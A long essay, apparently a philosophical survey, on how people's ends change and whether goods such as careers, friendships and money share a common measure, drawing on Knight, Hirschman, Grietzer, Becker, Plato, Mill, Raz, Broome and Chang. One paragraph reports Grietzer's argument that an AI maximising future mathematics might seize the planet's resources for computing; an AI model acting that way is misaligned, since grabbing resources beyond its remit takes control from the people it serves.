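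Economists can accept nearly all of this, since Schmidtz deliberately uses only means and ends. The order of events should bother them, though, because young Kate's ends are too vague to rank the careers in front of her, and she acquires a definite ranking partly by choosing a career. The one-ranking claim could therefore become true of Kate by forty even if it was false when she was seventeen.

### Wanting better wants

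Schmidtz thinks people search for new ends mainly at turning points, while Knight thinks they do it all the time. Knight argued that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants", rather than satisfaction of the wants he already has. People often strive for what they think they ought to want, as when a man sits through operas because he wishes he liked opera. Knight thought that anyone who compares his wants carefully soon finds that he is criticising standards, which is a different activity from comparing given magnitudes.

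This explains why Knight called a chess player's aim of capturing pieces provisional. If capturing pieces were her final end, she would look for the weakest opponent. Keen players usually look for someone slightly better, who will capture more of their pieces and teach them to want a subtler kind of victory. Knight thought each end was partly a means to the next want.

Knight drew his evidence from everyday observation and literature. He wrote that people would refuse to live in a utopia where everything ran smoothly, and that a man with nothing to worry about falls in love, hunts lions or takes up some absorbing game. He overstates the point. A hungry person wants dinner rather than a more refined appetite, and many people are content to want the same things at sixty that they wanted at thirty. New wants are also not always better ones. Knight himself quotes the economist J. M. Clark's remark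 that one department of a business supplies the desires that the other departments are to satisfy.

Knight saw that it is hard to say what makes one want better than another. To criticise an end, a person needs a standard, and the standard looks like another end. If it is, he is only weighing one end against another, and economists already have a theory of that. Knight's answer was that the criticism of values is not a science. It resembles literary criticism, in which some opinions are better than others even though no rules settle the matter. A reader may reasonably find this unsatisfying, but the same reader probably thinks that some novels are better than others and could not give a rule for judging them.

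The economist Albert Hirschman (1985), in *Against Parsimony*, wanted to build some of these complications into economics. He modelled people as having preferences about their own preferences, such as a smoker's wish that she did not want cigarettes. *Shifting Values* explains that Hirschman counted a change of taste as a change of values if it followed from such reflection. People argue about values and do not revise them simply because prices have changed. *“Good and Bad” (not “Good or Bad”)* (2016) argues that experiments broadly support him, including on preference change under reflection, and that market society changes preferences for better and for worse.

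Hirschman's other complication concerns striving for truth, beauty, justice, liberty or love, where nobody can calculate the outcome in advance. Economists normally subtract the effort of an activity from the benefit of its result. A woman deciding whether to march against a dictator might value the slight improvement she makes to the chance of success at 2, and put the effort of marching all day at 5. On the usual calculation, marching leaves her 3 worse off, so she should stay at home. In *Shifting Involvements* (1982), Hirschman proposed that for public action of this kind people add the effort to the hoped-for result instead of subtracting it, which would give marching a value of 7 and lead her to go.

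An economist could reach the same answer by listing marching among the things she enjoys, and that works as bookkeeping. But she does not enjoy it as she would a long walk, and she would get nothing from marching in support of the dictator. Marching is worthwhile to her because of its aim, even when her part in achieving that aim is tiny. Anyone who lists the effort and the aim as separate benefits has to add that the effort is of no benefit to her without the aim.

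### Mathematics without a final goal

Peli Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, published in The Gradient, goes further than Hirschman and argues that rational people act within practices and do not have goals. Grietzer takes the term "practice" from MacIntyre and uses it for a network of actions, dispositions, resources and standards for judging actions. To act in a practice is to "promote x x-ingly". For example, a mathematician advances mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a friend deepens a friendship by being a good friend.

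The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao observes that work with one good quality, such as an elegant proof or a strong theorem, tends to lead to work with others, and that the best work belongs to a larger story that goes on generating good mathematics. Someone who thinks in terms of goals could read this as advice about planning, where elegant proofs are the goal and a feeling for the larger story is a means of producing more of them. Grietzer instead concludes that the qualities promote one another because they are aspects of a single excellence, which mathematicians learn to recognise by doing mathematics. Tao's observation fits both readings, so it does not settle which is right.

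Grietzer's view also depends on an empirical condition: of the things a mathematician can do as a mathematician, doing the best mathematics must also be roughly what most helps later mathematics. Acting seems to meet a similar condition. A good actor in a regional theatre attracts better directors, who make her better still. For someone who wants a great stage career, this works about as well as first becoming president of the United States, which would make directors eager to help.

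The condition can fail, as in a case Grietzer describes in a footnote. A billionaire promises mathematics 100 billion dollars if the distinguished mathematician Jacob Lurie does some long division by hand. The long division is dull mathematics, but it would help the subject more than almost any theorem. Grietzer sets the case aside as unusual. It is unusual, but nearly everyone who loves mathematics would still want Lurie to spend ten minutes on the division. They want to do mathematics well, but they also want mathematics to flourish, and this second desire looks very much like a goal.

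A different case supports Grietzer. A mathematician has spent five years trying to prove a theorem when a stranger sends her a correct and beautiful proof. She may well be heartbroken as well as pleased, because she wanted to find the proof herself. If she wanted only for somebody to prove the theorem, she should be delighted.

Neither case shows that she lacks a utility function, and the essay does not claim that she lacks one. Grietzer concedes that anyone can rewrite a policy as a utility function, though perhaps an unnatural one, and the essay gives one for virtues such as kindness. The agent adds two scores, one for how kind the present action is and another, with a lower ceiling, for how much kindness her later actions will contain. The same formula can describe a mathematician. In this example, the ceilings are 10 for the present action and 6 for later actions, and the donation is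 large enough to support her own research for life.

| Option | Quality of the work now | Quality of her later work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a superb paper | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Write a slightly weaker paper that opens a new field | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Do long division for the billionaire | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A person can accept a small loss of quality now for a large gain later, refuse a large loss whatever it would bring, and still have a complete ranking and choose the option ranked highest. The claim that rational people have no goals therefore amounts to the narrower claim that they care how they bring things about as well as what they bring about. This is plausible, and it counts against any theory that judges actions by their results alone, but not against the claim that rational people choose by a single ranking.

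Even someone who cared only about results would have a reason to want others to act this way. Grietzer cites Liam Kofi Bright's paper *On Fraud* for the argument that scientists who tried to maximise truth would use fraud and other foul means to spread what they believed. Grietzer's essay applies the same argument to AI. A system that maximised the future amount of mathematics might seize the planet's resources for computing, whereas one that promoted mathematics mathematically would try to influence the future only through its proofs. Grietzer admits that the boundary is hard to draw, since a working mathematician also has to catch the bus and an AI mathematician has to obtain computing power.

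### What an activity costs

Economists have long recognised that workers care about more than pay. In Book I of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the overall balance of advantages and disadvantages tends to become equal across jobs in the same neighbourhood. If people are free to choose and change their work, they will crowd into any job that is plainly better than the rest until it loses its advantage. Pay then varies to make up for other differences between jobs, such as how pleasant the work is, how hard it is to learn, how steady it is, how much trust it involves and how likely a beginner is to succeed.

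Adam Smith gave examples of pay varying with how pleasant the work was. A blacksmith seldom earned as much in twelve hours as a coal miner earned in eight, because the smith's work was cleaner, safer and done in daylight. The public executioner earned more for the work he did than anyone in a common trade. Hunters and fishermen were very poor because so many people enjoy hunting and fishing that more take them up than can live comfortably by them.

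The fishermen are the economists' best example. People fish for its own sake, and the market puts a price on this without anyone explaining what is good about fishing. Similarly, Ruth gave up 25,000 a year to teach instead of working as an accountant, so teaching instead of accounting is worth at least that much to her. The accountants could find the exact figure by raising their offer until she wavered. If she held out until they offered 95,000, the figure would be 50,000, the difference between that offer and her teaching salary. The gap between the two jobs' actual salaries need not match her figure, because the gap depends on the graduates who are nearly indifferent between the jobs, and Ruth may not be one of them.

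The Chicago economist Gary Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, extended this reasoning from jobs to the rest of life. He assumed that households want what they make out of goods and time, rather than the goods themselves. Seeing a play takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time, and sleeping takes a bed, a house and time. If one unit of an activity uses *b* units of goods at a price of *p*, and *t* hours that could have earned a wage of *w*, its full price is *pb* + *tw*. The household chooses how much of each activity to have, with a total cost no greater than its *full income*. With a constant wage, full income is what the household receives without working plus what it would earn by working every available hour.

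| | Play | Delivered dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Money cost | 30 | 60 |
| Hours | 3 | 0.5 |
| Full price at a wage of 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Full price at a wage of 40 | 150 | 80 |

When the wage doubles, the price of the play rises from about 1.3 to nearly 1.9 times that of the dinner. If the household's other income falls by enough to cancel the gain in wealth, Becker's theory lets him predict, without knowing why people enjoy the theatre, that the household will switch towards activities that use more goods and less time, and will usually work longer hours.

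This model treats every choice between kinds of activity as a choice of how much of each to do, and the amount may be zero, as it is for people who never go to plays. This describes ordinary life better than philosophers sometimes allow. People decide whether to practise music on Tuesday and what else they could do with the hour, but few ever decide for or against music as a whole. The model can also allow for a listener who gains nothing by playing a forty-minute symphony at double speed, since it can treat the forty minutes as fixed.

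Becker's model fits Ruth less well. In the basic version, hours at work bring in money and nothing else. An economist can repair this by treating teaching as an activity that pays 45,000. But Becker also assumes that when one hour serves several activities, the household can divide its cost among them in exactly one way. An hour in Ruth's classroom earns her money, teaches children to read and is something she loves doing, largely because the children are learning. There is no obvious way to divide the cost of that hour. This is more of a problem for working out what each activity costs than for the theory of choice, because she can still rank the whole hour against a better-paid hour at the accountants.

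A more serious limit is that a price records what somebody will give up for an activity by her standards at the time. MacIntyre's child will not play chess at first unless someone gives him sweets. Two years later he might spend his own pocket money on a chess set. Both prices are accurate, but they do not explain how his standards changed, or whether he was right to let them change.

### When a choice changes the chooser

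The child did not plan to become a chess player, but adults sometimes know that a decision will change what they care about. In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit called such a decision *opting* if the person makes it knowingly, cannot undo it, and remains haunted by the alternative. She described a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had when they had children. He eventually had a child and became boring, but he was happy.

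The American philosopher L. A. Paul added a problem about knowledge in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach people things they could not have learned in any other way. Having a child may do this and also change what a person values. If so, people deciding whether to have a child cannot work out what parenthood would be worth to them by imagining it, and their preferences will have changed by the time they find out.

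Suppose the reluctant father scores the two lives like this.

| Life | By his present standards | By the standards he would have in that life |
|---|---|---|
| No children | 7 | 7 |
| Children | 5 | 9 |

By his present standards he should stay childless, and he would never regret it. If he has children, he will be glad that he did. He cannot choose the option with more utility until he decides whether to measure utility by his present standards or by those he would have as a parent.

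Some defenders of the standard theory reply that he should treat his future tastes like any other uncertain fact and ask people who have made the choice. This answers a good part of Paul's worry about knowledge. A man who has never tasted durian can learn something useful from the faces of people who have. The evidence needs care, because parents who say they are glad are speaking from the right-hand column. For careers, he could at least ask both people who left and people who stayed. Better evidence would make the 9 more reliable, but he would still have to decide how much that 9 should count.

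In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), George Stigler and Becker denied that there are two columns. They proposed that basic tastes stay fixed while people build up skills and experience that change what they get from an activity. On this view, a listener who comes to love music always wanted musical enjoyment, and years of listening have taught him to get more of it from each hour. This describes the child at chess well, but it is a strained description of a butcher who becomes convinced that killing animals is wrong. The butcher thinks he was mistaken to enjoy meat, which is different from becoming less efficient at getting enjoyment from it. An economist can always assume that he had some deeper want from the start, but if she can identify it only after his conversion, it would not have helped him decide.

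The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts that values change, and argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should take a weighted average of the values he has at different times. If the reluctant father gives his present standards a weight of *k*, the life with children scores 5*k* + 9(1 − *k*), or 9 − 4*k*, which is more than 7 if *k* is less than a half. The method gives a definite answer if his scores before and after are on the same scale and he has some way to choose the weight, but two men with the same scores could reasonably choose different weights and so lead different lives.

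Giving much weight to future standards also has a drawback, because a change can itself cause the person to approve of it. A drug that made its users rate any life at 10 would look like an excellent choice by those standards. Schmidtz describes a milder case, a chess grand master who is completely satisfied because he has lost the capacity to care about anything except chess. He may have less to live for than he could have had, though he would be unlikely to notice. Schmidtz adds that outsiders should be slow to say this about any particular grand master.

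Many people never face the choice in this form, because they move from one kind of activity to another in small steps. Ullmann-Margalit called this *drifting*. Ruth might have volunteered at a school one afternoon a week, then two, and then taken a term's leave from the accountants. At each step she would have been choosing an amount, much as Becker describes, and could have gone back. But each term would also have changed her a little, and by the time the accountants offered her 95,000, she might have been comparing the jobs by standards she did not have when she started.

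## Whether different goods share a common measure

If Ruth could measure the value of a year's teaching and a year's pay in the same unit, she could choose a job by arithmetic. People have hoped for such a unit since at least Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). In it, Socrates persuades Protagoras that if living well depends on choosing the greater pleasure and the smaller pain, people need an art of measurement.

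### Socrates and the man who drinks too much

Socrates thinks most people are wrong to believe that a man can know what is best, be free to do it, and still do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Philosophers call acting this way weakness of will, or *akrasia*. A man who stays out drinking, knowing how he will feel the next day, seems to be a clear case.

Socrates first asks what is bad about such acts. People answer that the acts lead to disease and poverty, which are painful, and nobody objects to the enjoyment itself. Similarly, people call surgery and military service good, although painful, because they lead to health, safety or wealth, and so to pleasure or relief from pain. Socrates' imagined opponents cannot name any other end, so he concludes that they use "good" for what is pleasant and "bad" for what is painful. Protagoras had said earlier that some pleasant things are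 not good, but he goes along with the argument.

Socrates then replaces "pleasure" with "the good". If the two are the same, the drinker does what he knows to be bad because the good overcomes him, which sounds ridiculous. Socrates can make sense of this only if the drinker is accepting a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. An opponent might say that the pleasure comes tonight and the pain tomorrow. Socrates replies that they still differ only in pleasure and pain, and that distance makes pains look smaller, just as it makes trees look smaller. Suppose the drinking brings 5 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of pain tomorrow, and a day's distance halves the apparent size of the pain. The man compares 5 with 4 and keeps drinking. If he could measure, he would compare 5 with 8 and stop. Socrates concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

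Socrates moves too quickly from knowing what is better to doing it. The moon looks larger near the horizon even to someone who has measured it, and a man who knows that going home would bring him more pleasure than a drink may still find the drink more attractive because it is nearer. To rule this out, Socrates has to assume that people are drawn most strongly to whatever they believe is most pleasant. That is easier to accept if all value is of one kind, because going home then offers more of everything the drink offers. Pasnau, in *Where Socratic Akrasia Meets the Platonic Good*, thinks the argument has considerable force, but only for an idealised agent who grasps that value is unitary and homogeneous.

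Most readers of Plato's *Protagoras* have assumed that Socrates needs a unit of pleasure. Richardson (1990), in *Measurement, pleasure, and practical science in Plato's Protagoras*, doubts this. He points out that neither hedonism nor a common measure implies the other. He finds nothing in the dialogue that requires a homogeneous unit and thinks its arguments work without one, though he does not claim to have proved that Plato had no such unit in mind.

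The drinker's case supports Richardson. Plato gives no figures for the pleasure or the pain, and Socrates needs only the fact that tomorrow's pain is larger than tonight's pleasure. He compares the wise person to a practised weigher, but a pair of scales can show which of two parcels is heavier without giving a weight for either. A shopkeeper can get numbers from her scales by counting identical weights. Socrates never suggests what could serve as the weights for pleasure, and he postpones the question of what kind of art this measuring is.

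### What a single unit would do to love and grief

Wiggins (1980), in *Weakness of Will, Commensurability, and the Objects of Deliberation and Desire*, notes that Aristotle called the idea of a universal unit for goods absurd in the *Politics* and denied elsewhere that knowledge and money have a common measure. Wiggins finds no sign in the *Nicomachean Ethics* of a measure that covers the noble, the useful and the pleasant. On his reading, Aristotle needed only the weaker claim that a person who has to act can ask which course is better from the point of view of *eudaimonia*, or living well, and see the answer. A person could decide in this way that teaching would make the better life, without measuring anything.

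Wiggins also reversed Socrates' argument. If having only one kind of value would make weakness of will impossible, the existence of weak-willed people suggests there are several. On this account, the drinker is charmed by something about the evening in the bar that an early night does not offer at all. Nussbaum argued similarly. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even Michael Stocker, a committed pluralist, rejected the argument. He argued that someone who values only pleasure can know that one option is more pleasant and still feel drawn to the other because it is unusual, since being charmed by a thing is different from valuing it. Stocker seems to be right, because people sometimes take one sweet now when they know they could have two in ten minutes, even though both options consist of sweets.

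The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum also argues, in *Plato on Commensurability and Desire* (1984), a symposium with Rosalind Hursthouse, that truly believing in a common measure would change people's love, fear and grief as well as their decisions. Followed rigorously, the belief could lead "to the end of human life as we currently know it". Someone who loses a twenty-pound note and receives another has lost nothing. Likewise, if a man's value to his wife were an amount of some general good, a second husband with the same amount should leave her no worse off than before the first one died. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, adds that if one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, parents' feelings about losing them should differ only in degree.

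Few people would want to be like that, but a belief can be true and still be miserable to live by. The argument also assumes that feelings should depend only on amounts of value. A mother of twins may think that their lives are worth the same, but if one of them died, a third child whose life was worth just as much would not console her.

In a comment to the United States government on how it should review regulations, Nussbaum argues more directly that it is "profoundly irrational" to treat health and free speech as two sources of one thing called utility. She says Americans would protest if the Supreme Court thought it could make up for a loss of religious liberty by giving people a very large amount of something else, such as the right to vote. In *Flawed Foundations*, she complains that the law and economics movement, which applies economics to legal questions, is deeply committed to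 a common measure for all of a person's ends and has ignored criticisms that go back to Aristotle.

Nussbaum is surely right that extra votes would not make up for lost religious liberty. But two goods can share a common measure even when more of one does not make up for losing the other. Ten extra left shoes do not make up for a missing right shoe, yet a shopkeeper could measure the usefulness of any pile of shoes by counting the wearable pairs. Nussbaum could reply that religious liberty matters in itself, while a shoe matters only as half of a pair. That supports pluralism about value, but a pluralist can still accept a common unit.

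### The book and the flannels

Economists can point out that people treat unlike goods as equal in value whenever they shop. According to Chang, even Aristotle hinted that a currency might measure goods well enough for practical purposes. Wicksteed describes a man who decides that a certain book and a set of flannels are each worth a guinea to him, and no more. Wicksteed infers that the man has equated them, and that equal things must have a common measure. The man cannot wear the book or educate himself with the flannels, but both satisfy wants and might please him equally.

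Wicksteed's equality holds at the margin, between this book and these flannels, given what the man already has. In a cold January he might pay five guineas for his first set of flannels and only a few shillings for his fourth. Wicksteed makes a similar point about a slice of bread and butter, which is worth more relative to a pipe of tobacco or a sunset when a person has not eaten for hours. So the man has not decided what warmth in general is worth compared with learning in general. He might refuse to give up reading for any number of flannels and still hesitate between this book and this set.

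The man's hesitation between the book and the flannels does not clearly show that they would give him equal amounts of some underlying good. Wicksteed compares the case with farming, where a little extra labour can make up for a small loss of land. Economists can treat the land and the labour as equivalent because the crop is the same size either way and anyone can weigh it. For the book and the flannels, Wicksteed appeals to the buyer's "general vitality", or the sense that each would enrich his life equally. Nobody can weigh vitality, and the main evidence that the two purchases supply the same amount of it is that the man would pay a guinea for each, which vitality was supposed to explain.

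A hedonist could say that the man expects equal pleasure from each, but the man may instead have weighed warmth against learning without reducing either to anything else. The English philosopher Bernard Williams, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, thought people do this all the time, for instance when they weigh beauty against cost. He called the assumption that they need some third consideration to do it "utterly baseless". On this view, the guinea is the result of the man's weighing and doesn't show that he used a common measure, just as an agreed price doesn't show that buyer and seller wanted the same thing.

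Even if there is an underlying good, guineas do not measure it accurately. Suppose each further guinea the man spends makes him give up something more important. If he would pay at most one guinea for the book and two for a coat, the coat is worth more than twice as much to him as the book, because spending the second guinea makes him give up more than spending the first. He also may not value the book and the flannels exactly equally. If he did, a shilling off either price should decide his choice, but philosophers doubt that a small bonus would decide a choice between careers.

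Wicksteed's argument shows that people can set rates of exchange between things that serve quite different wants, which is nearly all he needed for a theory of markets.

### Regretting the lesser good

Another argument that there are different kinds of good starts from the regret people feel after choosing correctly. Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, gives the example of a mayor who rightly builds a highway through a forest to relieve congestion and regrets the loss of the forest. Her regret seems reasonable. Yet if all value is of one kind, the highway provides more of it than the forest did, and it is hard to see what she has lost, just as someone who chooses twenty pounds over ten has no reason to miss the ten.

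Stocker (1996) defends a version of this argument. He accepts that many regrets, including regret at one's own weakness, do not require several values. A monist can also wish that the best available option had been better. But Stocker thinks there must be more than one value when a person rationally regrets not doing something she could have done, even though she believes she should have done what she did. Johnson (1996) gives the example of someone who chooses the more pleasant of two holidays. If the other holiday offered a different kind of pleasure, it may have been the best of its kind, so there is something to regret. If it offered only less of the same pleasure, the chosen holiday lacked nothing that the other would have supplied.

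Hurka (1996) replies that choosing a greater good can mean losing a smaller one even when both are of the same kind. Suppose you can give 10 units of pleasure to Bea or 5 units to Alan, and you rightly choose Bea. If both pleasures would have gone to Bea, the 10 units would include the 5, as twenty pounds includes ten. But Alan has received nothing, and you can regret that even if pleasure is the only good. Hurka says the same about pleasures at different times, and about pleasures that feel different, such as eating bagels and discussing philosophy. He thinks people should care about each good in proportion to its value, so some regret for the smaller good is natural when they cannot have both.

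Stocker answers that regret requires more than a different instance of the same good. He says nobody could sensibly regret seeing the film *Fargo* at one New York cinema when another would have given exactly the same pleasure. If it makes sense to regret Alan's loss, this is because Alan matters separately from Bea, so Stocker concludes that their pleasures are different values. He suspects Hurka of hiding this plurality in the rule for deriving what people should do from what is good. Hurka replies that a theory is monist if it gives a single explanation of why all good things are good. He adds that if any theory that allows regret counts as pluralist for that reason, the claim that regret requires pluralism is empty.

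Stocker's position also quickly leads to many separate values. As Johnson notes, a scholar who has written the best paper she could may regret the one she did not write, which on Stocker's view would make each paper a separate kind of good. Hooker (1996) sides with Hurka and thinks a moderate list of goods, perhaps five or twenty, can explain every regret that Stocker's much longer list does.

Hurka seems to have the stronger argument about Alan, since it would be odd to need a new kind of good for every person. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the regret in this case is not moral, because nothing of moral importance is missing under a theory that counts only total pleasure. That looks more like a reason to care about who gets the pleasure than a reason to count more kinds of good.

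Hurka's argument is weaker when only one person is involved. McIntyre (1996) imagines someone who chooses a novel by Edith Wharton over a collection of her short stories and gets more pleasure from the novel, but misses finishing a story in one sitting. McIntyre asks why the reader would miss that experience if she did not value it in itself. If she does value it, she seems to value something besides the amount of pleasure. Hurka's best reply is that pluralists face a similar difficulty. They too have to explain why someone who has taken everything into account should dwell on the one respect in which the worse option was better.

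Whether different goods share a common measure does not depend on which of Stocker and Hurka is right. Both state Bea's pleasure and Alan's in units, and the figures would be the same if the two pleasures were different values. Likewise, Ruth can score both jobs in one unit, find that teaching scores higher, and still regret the pay she gave up.

### One kind of good without a unit

Goods of a single kind can also lack a common measure. Mill's higher and lower pleasures are an example, if both are simply pleasure. For Mill, the better of two pleasures is the one that all or nearly all people who know both would decidedly prefer, regardless of any sense of duty to prefer it. On the usual reading, intellectual pleasures can outweigh any amount of bodily pleasure.

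If no amount of one kind of pleasure can outweigh another kind, no ordinary unit can measure both. Suppose an afternoon with a good book is worth 100 units and a doughnut is worth 1. Then 101 doughnuts are worth more than the afternoon. If the doughnut is worth less than 1 but more than zero, some larger number of doughnuts will still be worth more than the afternoon.

Monists can try to keep a single unit of value by supposing that each doughnut adds less than the one before. If the first adds 1 and each later one adds half as much as the last, the total never reaches 2, so an afternoon worth 3 is better than any number of doughnuts. This works well for doughnuts eaten at one sitting, but it is less convincing for someone who eats one every Saturday and enjoys the last as much as the first. The philosopher James Griffin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, thought that a well-informed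 person might prefer a certain amount of one thing to any amount of another, even if the other never lost its appeal.

Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays draws from Mill the general lesson that different forms of the same good may not share a single scale. Lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news are both pleasant, but one pleasure is luxurious and the other is sharp. Chang adds that more of a quality is not always better, even when that quality is what matters. A host can be too friendly, so measuring how friendly he is would not show how well he does at being friendly.

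### A ranking without a unit

Mill's readers can rank pleasures without a common unit. They could compare any two lives by their higher pleasures first and use the lower ones only to break a tie, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. A life with 3 hours of poetry and no doughnuts would rank above one with 2 hours of poetry and a million doughnuts. This is hard to believe as a view about what makes a life go well, but it ranks every such pair of lives.

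An *ordinal* comparison ranks things, whereas a *cardinal* comparison also states in units how far apart they are. Some cardinal scales, such as a yardstick, have a meaningful zero and so support claims about ratios, such as that a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Chang points out that a Fahrenheit thermometer gives only differences, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Other comparisons are less exact. The British philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that two poets can be compared more precisely than a poet and a historian.

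Things can be compared even when they have no common unit, though people easily assume otherwise. The followers of Pythagoras discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, but anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. Likewise, nobody has a unit for both music and painting, but Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, Chang's example of a hopeless painter.

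Chang insists that every comparison is made in some respect, such as creativity. Blum uses this idea to answer monists who say that people can choose rationally between different goods only if a single deeper value settles the matter. Suppose a philosophy department must choose between a highly original thinker who knows little history and a completely unoriginal one who is slightly more sensitive to history. It should hire the first, because she has more philosophical talent. Talent is the standard, but it includes originality and historical sensitivity as separate parts. Closer cases are harder, because two sensible colleagues may give the parts different weights.

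The lack of a unit matters more when officials want to add up costs and benefits. Chang concludes in her 2013 article that if no unit covers every value, cost–benefit analysis cannot value goods accurately. In her earlier *Introduction*, though, she suggests that such methods may avoid the problem because they depend more on comparisons than on exact measurement. Suppose a regulator requires a machine guard that costs factories 2 million per life saved, but rejects another that costs 50 million per life saved. She has ranked combinations of lives and money without first putting a price on a life. If she is consistent, an observer can infer that her limit is between 2 and 50 million per life. Like the guinea, that limit describes what she is willing to exchange, and it does not show that a life and a sum of money contain different amounts of the same good.

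## Whether friendships and careers can be compared with money

Even without a common unit, ranking two options requires that one be better than the other or that they be equally good. Some philosophers think that two good careers, or a friendship and a sum of money, may not meet this condition. They argue from how little a small pay rise affects the choice between careers, and from the indignation most people would feel if offered money to give up a friend.

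### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. But if they were equally good, a slight improvement to one should make it better than the other, and it does not seem to. Chang calls this the *small improvement argument*. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives its general form, and with a rise of ten dollars as the improvement it goes like this:

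1. The career as a clarinettist is neither better nor worse than the career as a lawyer.
2. The career as a clarinettist with ten dollars more in salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The career as a clarinettist with ten dollars more is not better than the career as a lawyer.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
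5. So the original careers are not equally good, and since neither is better, they are *incommensurable*.

If the two careers were equally good, adding ten dollars to one would make it the better choice. Ten dollars does not settle the choice between them, so they are not equally good.

The statistician Leonard Savage had already hinted at a similar argument about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. If Ruth's preferences are like this, the accountants cannot find an exact salary at which she is indifferent between their job and teaching. She might start to waver at 85,000, waver just as much at 85,010, and be sure she prefers accounting only at 110,000. An economist who asked what teaching was worth to her could therefore get only a range.

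### Ignorance and vagueness

Perhaps one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the chooser cannot tell. In that case premise 1 or premise 3 is false, although nobody may know which. This is quite believable for careers, because nobody knows at twenty how thirty years in an orchestra will turn out. It is less believable for an example in Chang's *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (a chapter in a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz), in which a primary school teacher has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful. She can see both paintings, and it is hard to think of a further fact that would help.

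Ten dollars is also such a small improvement that a small error in judging the careers could hide its effect. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* therefore considers versions in which the improvement is huge. If a rise of 20,000 a year left the chooser as torn as before, a small error would not explain the indecision.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, another chapter of the collection, the British philosopher John Broome attributes the difficulty to the word "better", which has borderline cases. His example is a student, described by Jean-Paul Sartre, who had to choose in wartime France between staying with his mother and trying to join the Free French Forces in Britain. The journey could range from almost sure to succeed to almost sure to fail. Leaving is definitely better than staying in the first case and definitely worse in the last. In between, Broome thinks, it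 is indeterminate which is better, just as it is indeterminate whether a man with a little hair is bald. On this view, premises 1 and 3 of the small improvement argument are not definitely true, and at least one of them is false however "better" is made precise.

Broome's opponents can accept that "better" is vague at the edges. They think that for some journeys in the middle, leaving is definitely not better than staying, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good. Broome used to rule this out with a *collapsing principle*. In the student's case, the principle is that if staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is not definite that leaving is not better than staying, then leaving is definitely better. The idea is that leaving already has an advantage that staying lacks.

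Suppose there is a middle zone where staying and leaving are definitely incommensurable. Because "better" is vague, the zone must have a blurred upper edge, where staying is definitely not better and it is unclear whether leaving is. But the collapsing principle implies that leaving is definitely better in all these cases, which removes the blur. Broome considered the blur undeniable, so he concluded that there is no such zone.

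The principle has counterexamples. Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that it leads to a contradiction whenever there are borderline cases. In Elson's example, which Broome retells, a traveller wants to holiday in a large country but doesn't care how large it is beyond that. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France might be better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which for this traveller can be true only if France is definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

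Broome accepts the counterexample, although he thinks the principle may hold in more ordinary cases. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) tried to rescue the argument in *A more plausible collapsing principle* with a weaker principle, on which the option with the advantage is definitely either better or equally good. This principle avoids the holiday counterexample and still rules out definite incommensurability, but Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Elson agrees with Broome that incommensurability is vagueness, and *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends this view without any collapsing principle, so the counterexamples defeat one argument for the view but don't refute it.

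Chang has a different objection. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can settle the matter by agreeing to call him bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if a teacher arbitrarily declares Timmy's painting more beautiful than Tommy's, how the paintings compare remains as open as before. Chang adds that high stakes or anxiety cannot explain this, because very little depends on the paintings.

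Broome's side might reply that stipulation also fails for vague words that matter morally. If a judge arbitrarily calls a borderline act cruel, people can still wonder whether it was. Chang anticipates such a reply and answers that vagueness which stipulation cannot resolve is something new, rather than the familiar phenomenon that was supposed to explain hard choices. That seems fair, but it makes the disagreement narrower than it first looks, since both sides then think there is something unusual about borderline cases of "better".

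### Rough equality and parity

Other philosophers accept all the premises of the small improvement argument and agree that the careers are incommensurable, but deny that they are therefore *incomparable*. Two things are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them.

Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The First Poet is no better and no worse than the Novelist, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. It does not follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist. James Griffin and Parfit proposed calling such candidates *roughly equal*, by which they did not mean that the difference between them is small or that it hardly matters who wins. Parfit later called the relation imprecise equality, and insisted that the imprecision is part of "what we would know if we knew the full facts". This imprecision is therefore neither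 ignorance nor vagueness in the word "better", though he did not explain very clearly what it is. Andersson and Herlitz suspect that Griffin had something closer to vagueness in mind.

Chang argues for a fourth relation beside "better", "worse" and "equally good", and calls it being *on a par*. Michelangelo and Mozart are her example. Neither was more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be a mistake to call them equally creative. She uses a *chaining argument* to show that they are still comparable:

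1. Mozart was more creative than some very bad sculptor, so the two are comparable.
2. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the one before, leads from the bad sculptor up to Michelangelo.
3. Between very different things, a small difference of one kind cannot turn comparability into incomparability.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

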